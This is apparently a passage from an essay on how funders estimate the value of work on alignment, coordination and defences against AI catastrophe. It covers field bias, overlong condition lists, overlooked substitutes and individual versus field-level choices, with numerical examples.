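People tend to name their own field as the bottleneck. *Every point of intervention* attributes this partly to selection, since people have to specialise and those who think a problem is especially important choose to work on it. Others then spread the mistake by deferring to that choice without checking it. In the expert survey, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but O'Brien and colleagues had recruited them mainly from people who had published in those areas. The respondents may be right, but people in most fields would probably say the same about their own. One warning sign is someone who gives detailed reasons for their own condition and only a number for the others. A funder can ask alignment researchers to estimate the chance of coordination, and diplomats the chance of alignment, and see whether each group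 thinks the other's problem is easier.

Lists can also grow without limit, and each added item lowers the estimated chance of success even though nothing in the world has changed. Wiblin suggests ignoring any step that is at least 99% likely to happen, which helps with short lists but not with very long ones. If each of the survey's 105 research areas were a separate necessary condition with a 99% chance of being met, the chance of success would be only 35%, though nobody claims that they are all necessary. A funder who adds an item should return to the second step and check whether another item already covers it.

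Calling a condition "necessary" can lead people to overlook a substitute for it. Saeri reports that strict limits on AI development may matter less if safety knowledge and defences against dangerous AI are advanced enough. In the running example, if strong defences would prevent catastrophe in 40% of the cases where coordination fails, the chance of getting past that stage is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the chance of coordination then raises the chance of success by 0.011 instead of 0.018, while adding 0.1 to alignment raises it by 0.042 instead of 0.030. Missing a substitute therefore overstates the value of work on that condition and understates the value of work on the others. Researchers can look for substitutes by asking whether anyone can describe a believable world where the condition isn't met but catastrophe is still avoided.

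The last common mistake is to confuse one person's choice with the whole field's. A field may need people working on every condition without each person needing to do a little of everything. Likewise, good advice for the next person may be bad advice for the next thousand. In the running example, a point of alignment is worth 1.67 times as much as a point of coordination. Suppose the two kinds of work start out equally productive, and the value of one more alignment researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there. If there are 600 alignment researchers at the start, alignment's advantage disappears when there are 1,000, even if nobody new joins the coordination work, so the 300th newcomer should still choose alignment but the 500th should not.
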